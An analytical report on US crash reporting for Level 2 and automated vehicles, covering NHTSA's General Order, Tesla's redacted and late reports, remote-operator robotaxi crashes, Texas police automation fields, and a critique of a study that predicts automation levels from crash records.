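The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, asked NHTSA to record the specific SAE level in use immediately before impact, because Levels 3 and 4 have "very different functionalities" (IIHS, 2026). The request was part of its comments on renewing the order. It also asked for companies to report monthly mileage by location, which a later section on crash rates covers.

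IIHS had run into these problems in its own study of Level 4 cars. It discarded 25% of the unique records it examined because the incident wasn't on a public road, a person was driving manually, or there had been no crash. It then set aside 78% of the remaining crashes as less severe than those people typically report to the police, which left about 17 of every 100 records. Part of the difficulty was vague wording such as "minor damage," which seemed to mean a scratched bumper in some narratives and something as serious as a broken rear windshield in others. IIHS asked for coded damage types and for the injury scale used in police-reported crash data.

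State agencies also had a practical interest in the data. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, supported a three-year extension in its draft comments. Its members deal with these vehicles in crash investigations and roadside enforcement. According to NHTSA, the Texas and Virginia transportation departments commented on the reporting requirements and public access to the data.

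Other commenters wanted changes to the categories. In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, Marsh (2026) proposed standard definitions and metrics on behalf of the company Robo Shepherd. PrimeVitasAI wanted operators that charge fares for rides in Level 2 cars to file reports. NHTSA replied that it hasn't structured the requirements around particular uses, and that doing so would involve a larger overhaul.

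Carmakers mostly wanted to report less. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the data are of limited use for analysis because they aren't adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles travelled, but its recommended changes didn't include reporting either number. It said it would support a national data repository for ADS vehicles if states and cities could no longer impose their own reporting rules.

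NHTSA declined to add the SAE level or mileage to the form, replying that it can obtain both in follow-up investigations. This argument is reasonable for mileage, which companies would have to compile regularly and in a standard format. It is much weaker for the level, because the manufacturer already knows it and would only have to make one more choice from a menu.

Getting the level later also doesn't help NHTSA much with deciding what to investigate. If several Level 3 cars from different manufacturers had crashed soon after handing control back to the driver, the agency would want to notice the pattern before it opened an investigation. Its staff can often work out the level from the company's name and the unredacted feature version, but people outside the agency may not have that information.

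### What companies can keep confidential

A company can claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the automation feature version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. It ticks a box beside the field and sends a supporting request to NHTSA's chief counsel. For the feature version and the design domain, the software replaces the whole answer in the public copy. For the narrative, the company must put brackets around the words it wants to hide, or the claim is invalid.

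NHTSA still receives the full text. It withholds the claimed material from the public until the chief counsel rules on the request, so a redaction doesn't mean the agency has agreed that the information is a trade secret. State governments also get the redacted version, because NHTSA says federal law bars it from giving them the confidential one.

NHTSA also removes personal information. It withholds the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, gives dates only as a month and year, and can hide the address and coordinates. IIHS questioned why NHTSA redacts road names when other federal crash databases include them.

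The confidential fields are also the ones an outsider would use to work out the automation level. The feature version sometimes shows the level. In sample rows printed by Palit and colleagues, it was "Level 2" for a Lucid, "5th Gen" for a Waymo and "0" for a Tesla. They also search the narrative for the level, but this can't work when the company has hidden the text. Similarly, an entry of "Unknown, see Narrative" for the type of system doesn't help when the public narrative is blank. Tesla's redactions, covered in the next section, make this a large practical problem.

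Redacting the design-domain answer also hides whether a system failed under conditions it was meant to handle. NHTSA collects only a basic answer on this and refused to require more detailed categories because they would complicate the form.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension 5-4-2026* (2026) accepted that some technical specifications may need protection, but argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. IIHS asked NHTSA to prohibit companies from redacting entire narratives. That seems a sensible minimum, because a company could still redact a sentence about how its software works while disclosing that the car turned left into a motorcyclist. NHTSA said it would keep reviewing whether it could release more.

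### Why better telemetry produces more reports

Manufacturers that receive crash data from their cars can report far more crashes than those that don't. Suppose two manufacturers each have 1,000 Level 2 crashes in which an air bag deploys. One receives an automatic signal from 90% of its cars when this happens. The other relies on customers, who report 15% of the crashes to it and mention the Level 2 system. The first manufacturer will file about 900 reports and the second about 150, only because the first learns of more of its crashes.

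Crashes that a manufacturer never hears about are also missing from the "Other" file, which contains only crashes that companies reported without identifying the type of system.

Telemetry probably also affects which crashes get reported. NHTSA gives the example of a company that learns quickly of an air bag deployment but not whether anyone was hurt, whether the passengers wore seat belts or what the road surface was like. A signal triggered only by air bags would miss a low-speed crash that knocks down a pedestrian without setting off an air bag. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says air bag deployment is the most commonly met criterion in reports under the current order. That may partly reflect how manufacturers detect crashes, although air bags also deploy in many serious crashes.

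Companies record on the form how they first learned of the crash, with separate boxes for telematics (data sent by the car), complaints, police and the media, among others. This helps readers judge whether manufacturers' totals are comparable. They would not be if nearly all of one manufacturer's reports came from telematics and nearly all of another's came from complaints.

Later updates fill only some of the gaps, because companies don't have to look for the missing information. A change to the design-domain answer doesn't trigger an update by itself, but important new information about it would probably change the narrative, and that does trigger one. NHTSA expects companies to update about 9% of five-day Level 2 reports and 4% of five-day ADS reports. The lower ADS figure is consistent with those companies knowing more when they first report.

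### One crash, counted three ways

Suppose a privately owned car hits a parked van in March and an air bag deploys. The owner phones the manufacturer and says the car was "driving itself". The manufacturer files a five-day report that lists the type of system as unknown. The software supplier has data showing that a Level 2 system was engaged. Because this information is materially different, the supplier files its own report. In April the manufacturer obtains the data and updates its report.

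| Submission | Report ID | Version | System engaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer's report, March | A | 1 | Unknown |
| Supplier's report, March | B | 1 | Level 2 |
| Manufacturer's update, April | A | 2 | Level 2 |

Before the update, report A is in the "Other" file and report B is in the Level 2 file, so the crash appears once in each. After it, all three rows belong in the Level 2 file. Counting rows then gives three crashes, and keeping only the latest version of each Report ID gives two. An analyst gets the correct count of one only by also matching reports by "Same Incident ID", a code NHTSA generates to link reports of the same crash.

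Published studies don't always merge different companies' reports of the same crash. Palit and colleagues started with 2,703 rows and removed duplicates by Report ID, leaving 2,380. That method removes old versions of a report but would keep two companies' reports of the same crash. The resulting error was potentially larger in their data than it would be now, because the order then required both companies to report.

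Matching reports by incident can also fail. NHTSA warns that its code may be missing or wrong if a company enters the vehicle identification number incorrectly or leaves it out. The previous form had a field for other companies expected to report the same crash, which would have helped match the reports. Now NHTSA encourages a company that knows of another report to put that report's ID in the narrative, where a program can't find it as easily. IIHS asked for a database with one up-to-date record per crash. NHTSA said only that it would consider ways to present the data that help the public.

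The manufacturer's data might instead have shown that the owner switched the system off a minute before hitting the van. The correct number of reportable crashes would then be zero, but the manufacturer would already have filed its March report, because the order required it to report based on the phone call.

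## Tesla: crashes reported as Level 2 and as automated driving

Tesla reports a crash as Level 2 if a customer was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver assistance systems in its private cars. It reports a robotaxi crash in Texas as an ADS crash, even if an employee was in the car to supervise. The robotaxis use a modified version of Full Self-Driving, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla. Tesla may therefore have to report a minor robotaxi crash to NHTSA but not the same crash in a customer's car running similar software.

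### Classifying prototypes by design intent

Tesla's robotaxis, like Avride's, have counted as ADS vehicles from the start, because NHTSA counts a prototype as an ADS if its developer intends it to be one "in its mature form". Tesla started its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor, and began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. The same reporting requirements therefore apply to the robotaxis' crashes before and after that date.

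If NHTSA instead classified cars by what the human had to do, the Austin robotaxis would have been Level 2 until the monitors left and ADS afterwards. The number of reports would probably have jumped then, even if the software drove as well as before, because minor crashes would have become reportable. A developer could also avoid the broader requirements just by putting an employee in the car.

Minor prototype crashes can be useful to a regulator. In September 2025 a Tesla robotaxi turned into a parking lot in Austin and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) points out that another did the same thing in Dallas in May 2026, at 5 mph. Neither crash sounds serious enough for a Level 2 report. Together they suggest that the software may have trouble with thin chains across entrances, which would be good to know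 before a car hits one at a higher speed.

The main argument for classifying a system by what the human has to do is that a supervised prototype's crash record reflects the supervisor as well as the software. It is also easier to check whether someone had to watch the road than what a developer intends.

Design intent seems the better basis for deciding which crashes a company must report, because a change in staffing doesn't affect it. The human's task is more useful for analysing the crashes afterwards, and NHTSA could collect it in a separate field.

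### Whether a developer can choose the lighter rules

Tesla also sells rides in San Francisco, with drivers at the wheel to comply with California's rules, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. PrimeVitas AI (2026) wrote in its comments on renewing the order that an official of the state's Public Utilities Commission had confirmed that Tesla holds a limousine permit and operates a Level 2 system there. Tesla still markets the service as a "Robotaxi".

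PrimeVitas AI complains that a company can run what looks like a robotaxi service under the lighter rules by calling the system Level 2, which is why it wanted reports from Level 2 services that charge fares. Tesla's cars in San Francisco, which have a driver, are Level 2 vehicles, although its cars in Austin with an employee in the front were ADS vehicles. As the manufacturer, Tesla must report its cars' serious Level 2 crashes to NHTSA whoever is driving and whether or not anyone paid, so PrimeVitas AI goes too far in saying that the San Francisco service has no safety reporting requirements.

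NHTSA gave much the same answer, saying that ADS and Level 2 systems face "nearly identical" requirements for the most serious crashes, whether or not passengers pay a fare. It considers the extra ADS reports appropriate because an ADS performs the whole driving task without a driver's involvement. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) similarly describes these reports as part of the "greater degree of oversight" that an ADS's control of the vehicle warrants.

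The crash data for Level 2 and automated driving differ, even though the reporting requirements for serious crashes are nearly identical. Electrek described four robotaxi reports that Tesla filed between mid-May and mid-June 2026. Three were monthly reports, and the fourth was a five-day report on a crash after which the Tesla needed a tow. Tesla wouldn't have had to report any of the four if the cars had been Level 2, unless the fourth crash also met another criterion.

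A better reply to the critics is that choosing Level 2 requires the company to keep a human supervising, so it can't run an empty taxi. The company can therefore make this choice only while someone is in the car. Unfortunately, that is also when a developer is still learning what its software gets wrong, and when minor crashes are most informative.

The prototype rule might cover the San Francisco cars. Tesla runs driverless taxis elsewhere, so a critic could argue that the California service is an early version of that service. Tesla could reply that the San Francisco cars use the finished Level 2 product it sells to customers. NHTSA's response to the comments about fares didn't settle which reading is correct.

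### Tesla's Level 2 reports

By August 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,308 of just over 2,600 reported Level 2 crashes, according to heise online. A year later its total was nearly 4,000, about 85% of the industry's reports, by Lambert's count in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026). Tesla's highest monthly figure was for July 2026, with 236 crashes, four of them fatal (Lambert, *Tesla's record month*, 2026).

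Tesla's crash total may be large partly because its connected cars can alert it to crashes that other manufacturers never learn of, a difference that NHTSA warns about. Tesla's customers also probably drive more miles with driver assistance on than any other manufacturer's. For this reason, Lambert, a persistent critic of the company's secrecy, accepts that the large total isn't necessarily a problem.

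Changes in Tesla's crash numbers are a little easier to interpret than comparisons with other companies. Motorhead counted 950 Tesla crashes with air bag deployments from January to September 2026, up from roughly 350 in the same months of 2025. Air bag crashes have been reportable under every version of the order, so the 2025 amendment doesn't explain the increase. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven, and that city driving, which is harder, now makes up more of the mileage. Tesla says that drivers using Full Self-Driving have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers generally. The federal reports alone can't establish either side's case because they don't include mileage.

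The reports also reveal very little about individual crashes. Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, according to Lambert, and nearly always hides the software version and the answer about the operational design domain. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their narratives. Under the General Order, confidentiality requests should be "narrowly tailored", which is hard to reconcile with hiding nearly every narrative.

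Lambert has been trying to identify the fatal crashes anyway. The public data still include the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed and time of day. Lambert converts the time to the local time zone and looks for a news story about a fatal crash with the same details. Some of these stories described the crashes as ordinary accidents and didn't mention driver assistance. Even a confirmed match doesn't prove that the driver-assistance system caused the crash.

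### The audit of late reports

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla's crash reporting. Audit queries are the agency's standard process for reviewing whether a company has complied with the law. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports and says the crashes happened several months or more before Tesla reported them. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla submitted many of them in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. It told the agency that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem.

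The deadline runs from when the company has notice of a crash, so a long delay after the crash isn't automatically a violation. If a crash breaks a car's modem and Tesla hears nothing until the owner complains three months later, Tesla has five days from the complaint to report it. If the car instead sent its data on the day of the crash and Tesla's software failed to flag it, Tesla arguably had notice that day.

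NHTSA's questions seem intended to separate these cases. In the October version of *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash. It also requested a history of outages since August 2021 that affected database searches or the flow of data from cars, and a list of reports affected by faulty communication modules in the vehicles. The agency also asked whether Tesla had finished reviewing older data in which its systems had failed to identify reportable crashes.

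NHTSA also asked Tesla what it does when a customer or a lawsuit alleges something that the car's data don't support, and why it hadn't reported one crash that killed four people. According to the headline of the news article that the agency cited, Tesla blamed that crash on a drunk driver and denied that self-driving was at fault. An allegation is enough to require a report, so a manufacturer whose data conflict with the allegation must still report the crash and should update the report later.

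Tesla responded on the deadline, November 21, 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla called the answers an initial response and asked NHTSA to keep the marked material confidential permanently. It argued that competitors could learn how its cars transmit data and how it investigates incidents, and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand. The public therefore can't check Tesla's explanation. The audit appears to still be open in December 2026, with no published finding or penalty. At the current maximum daily penalty, 123 violations lasting 41 days each would reach the $139 million limit.

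Tesla reports more crashes because it detects more, but the audit also shows that this depends on its systems working. When they fail, the company can miss many crashes at once. Anyone who downloaded the federal data before Tesla filed the late reports would have seen too few Tesla crashes, with no indication that any were missing.

### Robotaxi crashes to late 2026

Motorhead counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, using the federal data available that November.

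| | Safety monitor aboard | No monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes | 19 | 24 |
| Crashes with an injury | 2 | 1 |
| Injury crashes involving hospital treatment | 1 | 1 |

The first 17 crashes, up to March 2026, all happened with a safety monitor aboard (Electrek). The average speed was 5.9 mph, according to EVWire, and in several cases the Tesla was already stopped when a car, bus, scooter or pedicab hit it.

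The driverless crashes began in May 2026, with about three a month until July, then nine in August and six in September. The increase could easily reflect a larger fleet. Electrek's July article cited a tracker that had found about 26 active Tesla robotaxis in Austin, Dallas and Houston. In October, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which opened a review of a petition about the robotaxis, estimated that there were 1,000. The two figures measure different things, since some of the 1,000 may not have been carrying passengers, but the difference is large. Motorhead argues that crashes still grew faster than mileage. With so few crashes a month, though, two or three more or fewer would change the trend considerably.

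Some of the newer crashes involve the Cybercab, whose compliance with safety standards is the subject of a separate inquiry. It had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Some of these may be among the 43, so adding the two numbers could count those crashes twice.

The injury counts also need careful interpretation. In September 2026 a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders later alleged that they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* gives the reported severity as a minor injury with hospitalisation. This may well be the driverless injury crash in the table. It is worth investigating, but very different from a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian.

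Until May 2026, Tesla redacted the narratives of its robotaxi crashes as well. Electrek reports that Tesla was the only company to do this for every ADS crash, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility all published detailed accounts. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" from disclosure. It then refiled its older reports with the narratives unredacted.

The narratives were mostly favourable to Tesla. Electrek, which had criticised the redactions for months, concluded that most of the crashes were caused by inattentive human drivers running into the robotaxis. Tesla's competitors had been publishing similar accounts all along without obvious harm, which weakens the case for redacting entire narratives in Tesla's Level 2 reports.

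### Crashes with a remote operator driving

The open narratives also revealed that Tesla employees had crashed some of the robotaxis while driving them remotely. Motorhead found five such crashes by September 2026, and Electrek describes three.

| Crash | What happened | Speed | Driver field marked "remote" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin, July 2025 | The car wouldn't move forward. The remote operator drove it over a curb into a metal fence. | 8 mph | No |
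| Austin, January 2026 | The monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote operator drove into a construction barricade. | 9 mph | No |
| Houston, May 2026 | The car had stopped on a dead-end street. The remote operator drove onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump. | 2 mph | Yes |

Both Austin crashes happened with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla has told regulators that its remote operators may drive a car at under 10 mph to reposition it or free it from a difficult spot (SelfDrivingCars360), and all three crashes fit that description.

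Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had never used remote driving. Its remote staff give the software guidance that it can reject. They also have a tool for moving a stuck car at 2 mph, but Waymo said it had used this only in training. Motorhead found no crashes involving a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

Tesla doesn't publish its number of remote interventions, so crash reports can't be used to work out how often remote driving goes wrong. Electrek notes that every Tesla remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is true of any crash report. Five low-speed crashes would be a decent record for ten thousand interventions but a terrible one for fifty.

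Remote driving doesn't by itself show that Tesla's system falls short of Level 4. A Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop without human help, and getting it moving again is a separate task. In four of the five crashes, according to the narratives, the car had already stopped or couldn't proceed. But the crashes show that Tesla depends on people to finish some trips, and a regulator assessing the service would want to know how often.

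The form is poorly suited to recording any of this. Tesla reported all five crashes with its system "verified engaged", although a person was driving according to the narratives. Those entries aren't necessarily false, given the order's 30-second window. If a robotaxi with a monitor aboard hits a fence, at least four different sequences of events could produce almost the same coded report.

| Who controlled the car at impact | System type | Engagement | Driver field |
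| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software, with the monitor watching | ADS | Engaged | Person in the car |
| The monitor, who took over five seconds earlier | ADS | Engaged | Person in the car |
| A remote operator, who took over 20 seconds earlier | ADS | Engaged | Person in the car, or remote |
| The software, following a remote operator's advice | ADS | Engaged | Person in the car, or remote |

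In the first case, investigators would examine how the software detects fences. In the second, they would ask whether the monitor caused the crash or was trying to prevent it. In the third, they would look at the remote operator's training, the camera views and the connection delay. In the fourth, they would ask whether the advice was wrong or the software followed it badly. Only the narrative can show which case occurred, so redacting it hides who was driving as well as the details of the crash.

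Even the narrative may be unclear. Tesla wrote that the Houston car's ADS "was being supported remotely" when the car entered the grassy slope, and called the employee a "remote assistance operator". These phrases suggest that the employee was giving advice, but Tesla wrote in the same report that the operator "continued to recover the vehicle" and hit the stump. The coded fields can also be wrong. In its narrative of a June 2026 crash in Austin, Tesla wrote that the robotaxi had stopped when an SUV reversed into it, but the movement field lists the robotaxi as "Backing".

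Read literally, the 30-second rule could exclude some remote-driving crashes. If the software hands over to a remote operator who drives for 40 seconds before hitting something, the ADS was not engaged within 30 seconds of the crash, unless the company counts the system as engaged while the operator drives. Tesla reported the five known crashes anyway, but another company could interpret the order differently and not report such crashes.

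## Texas: automation levels in police reports and a model that predicts them

Police reports don't depend on a car sending data to its manufacturer, so they could fill some of the gaps in the crash reports that companies submit to federal regulators, if officers can tell what the automation was doing. Texas requires officers to record the automation level, and a team at Texas State University has used these entries to train models that predict the level from the rest of the report.

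### Automation on police crash forms

Each American state designs its own crash form. A voluntary national guideline, the Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria (MMUCC), recommends fields and codes so that researchers can compare records across states. According to Government Technology, a news outlet for state and local officials, the 2017 edition included automation levels and the systems used. Officers were not yet expected to be able to collect this information, but the fields were included to warn police forces to prepare to do so. NHTSA's *MMUCC Crash Report* (2017), a model form for that edition, records a crash in numbered fields with coded answers, and the Texas form has much the same design.

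NHTSA also runs the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a national database of crashes that kill someone within 30 days. It has fields for whether a vehicle had driving automation, at what level, and what level was in use. State analysts fill these in from police reports and other official records, so they can usually learn about automation only if an officer wrote it down. FARS might therefore show no automation in a fatal crash even though the manufacturer told another part of NHTSA that its system was on.

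Texas police officers complete two automation fields for each vehicle. "Autonomous Unit" records whether the vehicle has automation (yes, no or unknown). "Autonomous Level Engaged" records the level in use at the time of the crash. It has codes 0 to 5 for the SAE levels, code 6 for an equipped vehicle whose level the officer doesn't know, and code 99 if the officer doesn't know whether the vehicle had automation. In principle this is better than the federal form that companies complete, which has no field for the level.

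However, the rules connecting the two fields undo much of the benefit. Under the Texas Department of Transportation's *Instructions to Police for Reporting Crashes* (2024), an officer who answers "yes" for equipment must then enter a level from 1 to 5 or "level unknown". Level 0 is available only for vehicles without automation. If a car has adaptive cruise control but the driver hadn't switched it on, the officer can't record that the person was driving without automation. The least misleading entry is "level unknown", even if the officer knows the system was off.

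The department also tells officers to answer "yes" if the vehicle identification number shows that adaptive cruise control, lane centering or lane keeping assistance came as standard. But under J3016, lane keeping assistance that acts only briefly does not raise a car above Level 0. The table compares the correct engaged level with the entries an officer can make.

| Situation | Engaged level under J3016 | Entries the Texas rules permit |
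| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adaptive cruise control, switched on | 1 | 1 to 5, or "level unknown" |
| Standard adaptive cruise control, switched off | 0 | 1 to 5, or "level unknown" |
| Standard lane keeping assistance and nothing else | 0 | 1 to 5, or "level unknown" |
| Optional Level 2 system in use, but the officer thinks the car has no automation | 2 | 0 |
| Car with a model year before 2000 | 0 | 0 |

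An "engaged" level in the Texas data may therefore mean only that the car had the equipment. The rules also changed during the period the Texas State team studied. The department added the new automation levels in June 2023, and its revision history lists new or updated rules for several fields, including the equipment field, on August 19, 2024. If the rule about standard features was among these changes, data for all of 2024 combine crashes from before and after it took effect.

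Driverless cars are a little easier to find. Officers can enter "Autonomous" as the type of person and in place of a driver's license, presumably when the car had no human driver. An analyst could compare these entries with the automation level and look into any crash recorded as Level 4 with a licensed driver, or as Level 1 with no human driver.

### How an officer could know the engaged level

Often the officer has to ask the driver which mode the car was in. In 2026 a car left the road in Katy, a suburb of Houston, and hit a house, killing a woman inside. The Next Web reported that the driver, according to the sheriff's office, said an automated driving assistance system was on. Drivers in general aren't very reliable on this point. They can be mistaken, and someone facing a charge may want to blame the system. Others may prefer not to mention a system they should have been supervising.

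Police sometimes cannot ask the driver whether automation was in use. In May 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, killing its driver. Tesla told NHTSA that its driver assistance system was "verified engaged". No police statement or news report had mentioned this, according to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*.

Police can determine the automation level much more easily when the vehicle is a robotaxi with empty front seats, and its operator can confirm over the phone what the software was doing. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute led a project that developed a guide to help police and other first responders recognize automated vehicles. Recognizing a test vehicle helps police determine its equipped or intended level but not its engaged level, because a prototype with an employee at the wheel looks the same whether the employee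 or the software was driving.

The vehicle's recorder or the manufacturer's data would be better evidence, but officers have little time to get it. Texas law gives them ten days to submit their report on a crash that injured or killed someone. If they learn more later, they must file a supplement. This allows for corrections, but someone has to obtain the data, which may happen after a death but is unlikely after a minor collision. Very few crashes are investigated as closely as the fatal San Antonio crash involving Ford's BlueCruise, where the NTSB, a federal board, analyzed the driver's actions and the performance of the car's collision warning and automatic braking.

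No published study appears to have checked Texas officers' automation entries against vehicle records, so the error rate of those entries is unknown, both for the automation level engaged and for the vehicle's automation equipment.

### Three models for predicting the level

Somvanshi and colleagues at Texas State treated the officers' entries as correct and tested whether a model could predict the automation level from the other fields. They argue that accurate classification would make crash investigations more reliable and help regulators write rules suited to each level.

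Their data came from the state's crash database for 2024. They left out Level 0 because its more than 600,000 crashes would have far outnumbered the other groups. That left 4,649 crashes, with 3,345 at Level 1, 1,148 at Level 2, and 156 at Levels 3, 4 and 5, which they combined because there were so few. The other fields covered the weather, lighting, type of road, speed limit, body style, what the vehicle hit, injuries, and the age, sex and ethnicity of a person involved. The variables they list don't include the car's make or model.

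Most of these fields differed only modestly between groups, but 18% of the Level 3 to 5 crashes involved a collision with a fixed object, compared with 8% at Level 1 and 6% at Level 2. Nobody died in the 156 Level 3 to 5 cases, but that means little because less than one death would be expected at the Level 1 death rate of 0.24%.

The team compared three neural networks. One of them, TabTransformer, converts each category, such as "wet road", into a list of numbers and adjusts them according to the other categories in the same record. The numbers for "wet road" can therefore differ between a crash on an interstate and one in a parking lot. A second network inside the model combines these numbers with any numerical fields and predicts the automation level.

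MambaAttention processes a record as a sequence and keeps a running summary in which earlier items gradually count for less. It uses this summary to adjust the weight of each new item. The fields on a crash form have no natural order, so it isn't obvious why a sequence model is used, though it may still work.

TabPFN's developers had trained it on about 100 million artificial tables, which taught it general ways of finding patterns in tables. Given a set of labeled crashes and an unlabeled one, it predicts the missing label without further training. Somvanshi and colleagues call this "zero-shot" prediction, but TabPFN still needs the labeled Texas crashes for comparison.

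### How the team balanced the data

A model that predicted Level 1 every time would be correct for 72% of the crashes in the original data. To prevent this, the team balanced the levels with SMOTEENN, a method that creates synthetic records and then deletes ambiguous ones.

The first step, SMOTE, picks a record from a small group, finds a similar record in the same group, and creates a new one partway between them. For example, one Level 3 to 5 crash might involve a 30-year-old on a 45 mph road and another a 50-year-old on a 55 mph road. SMOTE could create a third record with a 40-year-old on a 50 mph road and label it Level 3 to 5. The second step, edited nearest neighbors (ENN), compares each record with the ones most like it and deletes the record if most of those belong to a different group.

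| Group | Real crashes | Records after balancing | Synthetic records (minimum) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | 3,345 | 983 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 1,148 | 2,972 | 1,824 |
| Levels 3 to 5 | 156 | 3,345 | 3,189 |
| Total | 4,649 | 7,300 | 5,013 |

At least two-thirds of the final dataset was synthetic. The team used 60% of it for training, 20% for validation during development and 20% for the final test.

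The next table gives the test results. Precision is the share of records a model assigned to a group that actually belonged to it, and recall is the share of the group's records that the model found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Level 1: precision / recall / F1 | Level 2: precision / recall / F1 | Levels 3 to 5: precision / recall / F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
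| MambaAttention | 97% | 94 / 84 / 88 | 96 / 97 / 97 | 98 / 100 / 99 |
| TabPFN | 93% | 69 / 97 / 81 | 99 / 88 / 93 | 99 / 98 / 99 |
| TabTransformer | 63% | 42 / 84 / 56 | 61 / 50 / 55 | 79 / 68 / 73 |

MambaAttention correctly labeled all 669 of the Level 3 to 5 records in the test. TabTransformer had the most trouble with Level 2, labeling 176 of those records as Level 1 and 121 as Levels 3 to 5. Somvanshi and colleagues suggest that crashes in which a person and a system share control are harder to model. (They also count 629 correct Level 3 to 5 records for TabPFN. That would be 94% of 669, which doesn't match the 98% recall in their results.)

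### Why the test scores are too high

The test set had 669 crashes at Levels 3 to 5, but there were only 156 real crashes at those levels, so at least 513 of the 669 must have been synthetic. Synthetic crashes ended up in the test set because, as the paper describes the procedure, the team balanced the data before splitting it. A random split would put about 31 real crashes and 638 synthetic ones in the test set.

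The synthetic test records are also closely related to the training data. SMOTE makes each one from two real records. With 60% of the data in the training set, there is an 84% chance that the training set includes at least one of the two, and it probably also contains other synthetic records made from the same pair. MambaAttention's perfect recall is therefore mostly evidence that it can recognize blends of crashes in its training data, and very weak evidence that it could identify a new Level 4 crash.

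The deletions raised the scores too. ENN removes the records that look most like those of another group, which are the hardest to classify. It cut the real Level 1 crashes from 3,345 to 983, a loss of 71%, before the test. Leaving hard records out of the training data can be reasonable, but leaving them out of the test makes the task easier than it would be in practice, when a police department's records would include unclear cases.

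Even if the published recall figures were right, the model would do worse on the real mix of crashes. MambaAttention missed 16% of Level 1 records, which would be 535 of the 3,345 real ones. It would correctly identify about 1,114 of the 1,148 Level 2 crashes. Somvanshi and colleagues describe its errors at these levels as largely between adjacent levels. If it labeled every missed Level 1 crash as Level 2, it would give 1,649 crashes the Level 2 label, and only about 68% of those labels would be correct, compared with the published precision of 96%. Precision would fall because the real data have almost three times as many Level 1 crashes as Level 2 crashes, while the balanced data had three times as many Level 2 records as Level 1 records.

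The models' ranking would probably change as well. On the real mix of crashes, the published recall figures give an overall accuracy of about 88% for MambaAttention and 95% for TabPFN, which misses far fewer Level 1 crashes. Both numbers rely on recall figures from the flawed test, so neither is a good estimate of real performance, but they cast doubt on the paper's choice of MambaAttention as the best model.

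To work on all police reports, the model would also have to recognize Level 0 crashes, which the study left out. If it wrongly assigned a higher level to 1% of those 600,000 crashes, it would produce 6,000 false labels, more than the number of crashes in the study.

A fairer test would set aside real crashes for testing first, then balance only the training data. The test set would contain only about 31 real Level 3 to 5 crashes, so each one the model missed would lower recall by about three percentage points. Getting a stable result would require repeating the test with many different splits.

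Li and colleagues dealt with a similar shortage in their study of injury severity. They warn that a synthetic record can mislead the model trained on it if the record falls where there are hardly any real crashes or close to the boundary with another group. They used a committee of models, trained only on real crashes, to screen each synthetic record before using it. The screening checked whether the label was well supported, the record was clearly separate from other groups, the models agreed about it, and it resembled real crashes. The best version of this screening had the highest recall for minor injuries among the versions they compared. Similar screening might improve the Texas training data, though the final test would still need real crashes.

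### Whether the officers' labels are true

A model that perfectly predicted the automation levels in police reports would still reproduce the officers' mistakes. If officers in one county usually enter Level 3 for Teslas on Autopilot, a model trained on their reports will learn to do the same, and its wrong answers will match the reports used to test it.

The 156 crashes at Levels 3 to 5 are a good place to look for such mistakes. In 2024 the only Level 3 system on sale to private buyers in the United States was Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which worked only in California and Nevada. Nearly all genuine ADS crashes in Texas should therefore have involved vehicles that companies were testing or operating. Most of these vehicles were in big cities, and some were trucks on the highways between them. In the company reports to federal regulators that Palit and colleagues studied, crashes were concentrated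 in four cities, of which only Austin is in Texas, but those reports also included Level 2 crashes.

Officers placed 49 of the 156 crashes in rural areas and another 39 in towns with fewer than 50,000 people. Somvanshi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 94% of Level 4 crashes happen in urban settings. At that rate, only about nine of the 156 would have happened elsewhere. The two sources may define "urban" differently, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Automated trucks don't explain it either, since only one of the 156 vehicles was a truck tractor.

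Many of these crashes probably involved ordinary cars with Level 2 systems or lower. An officer could easily record a Tesla as Level 5 by mistake, because the company sold its system as "Full Self-Driving" and the Texas form describes Level 5 as "Full Automation".

Some of the 156 are probably genuine. The person's age is unknown in 21% of them, compared with 4% at Level 1, as would be expected if some of the cars had no driver. But age can also be missing because a driver left the scene.

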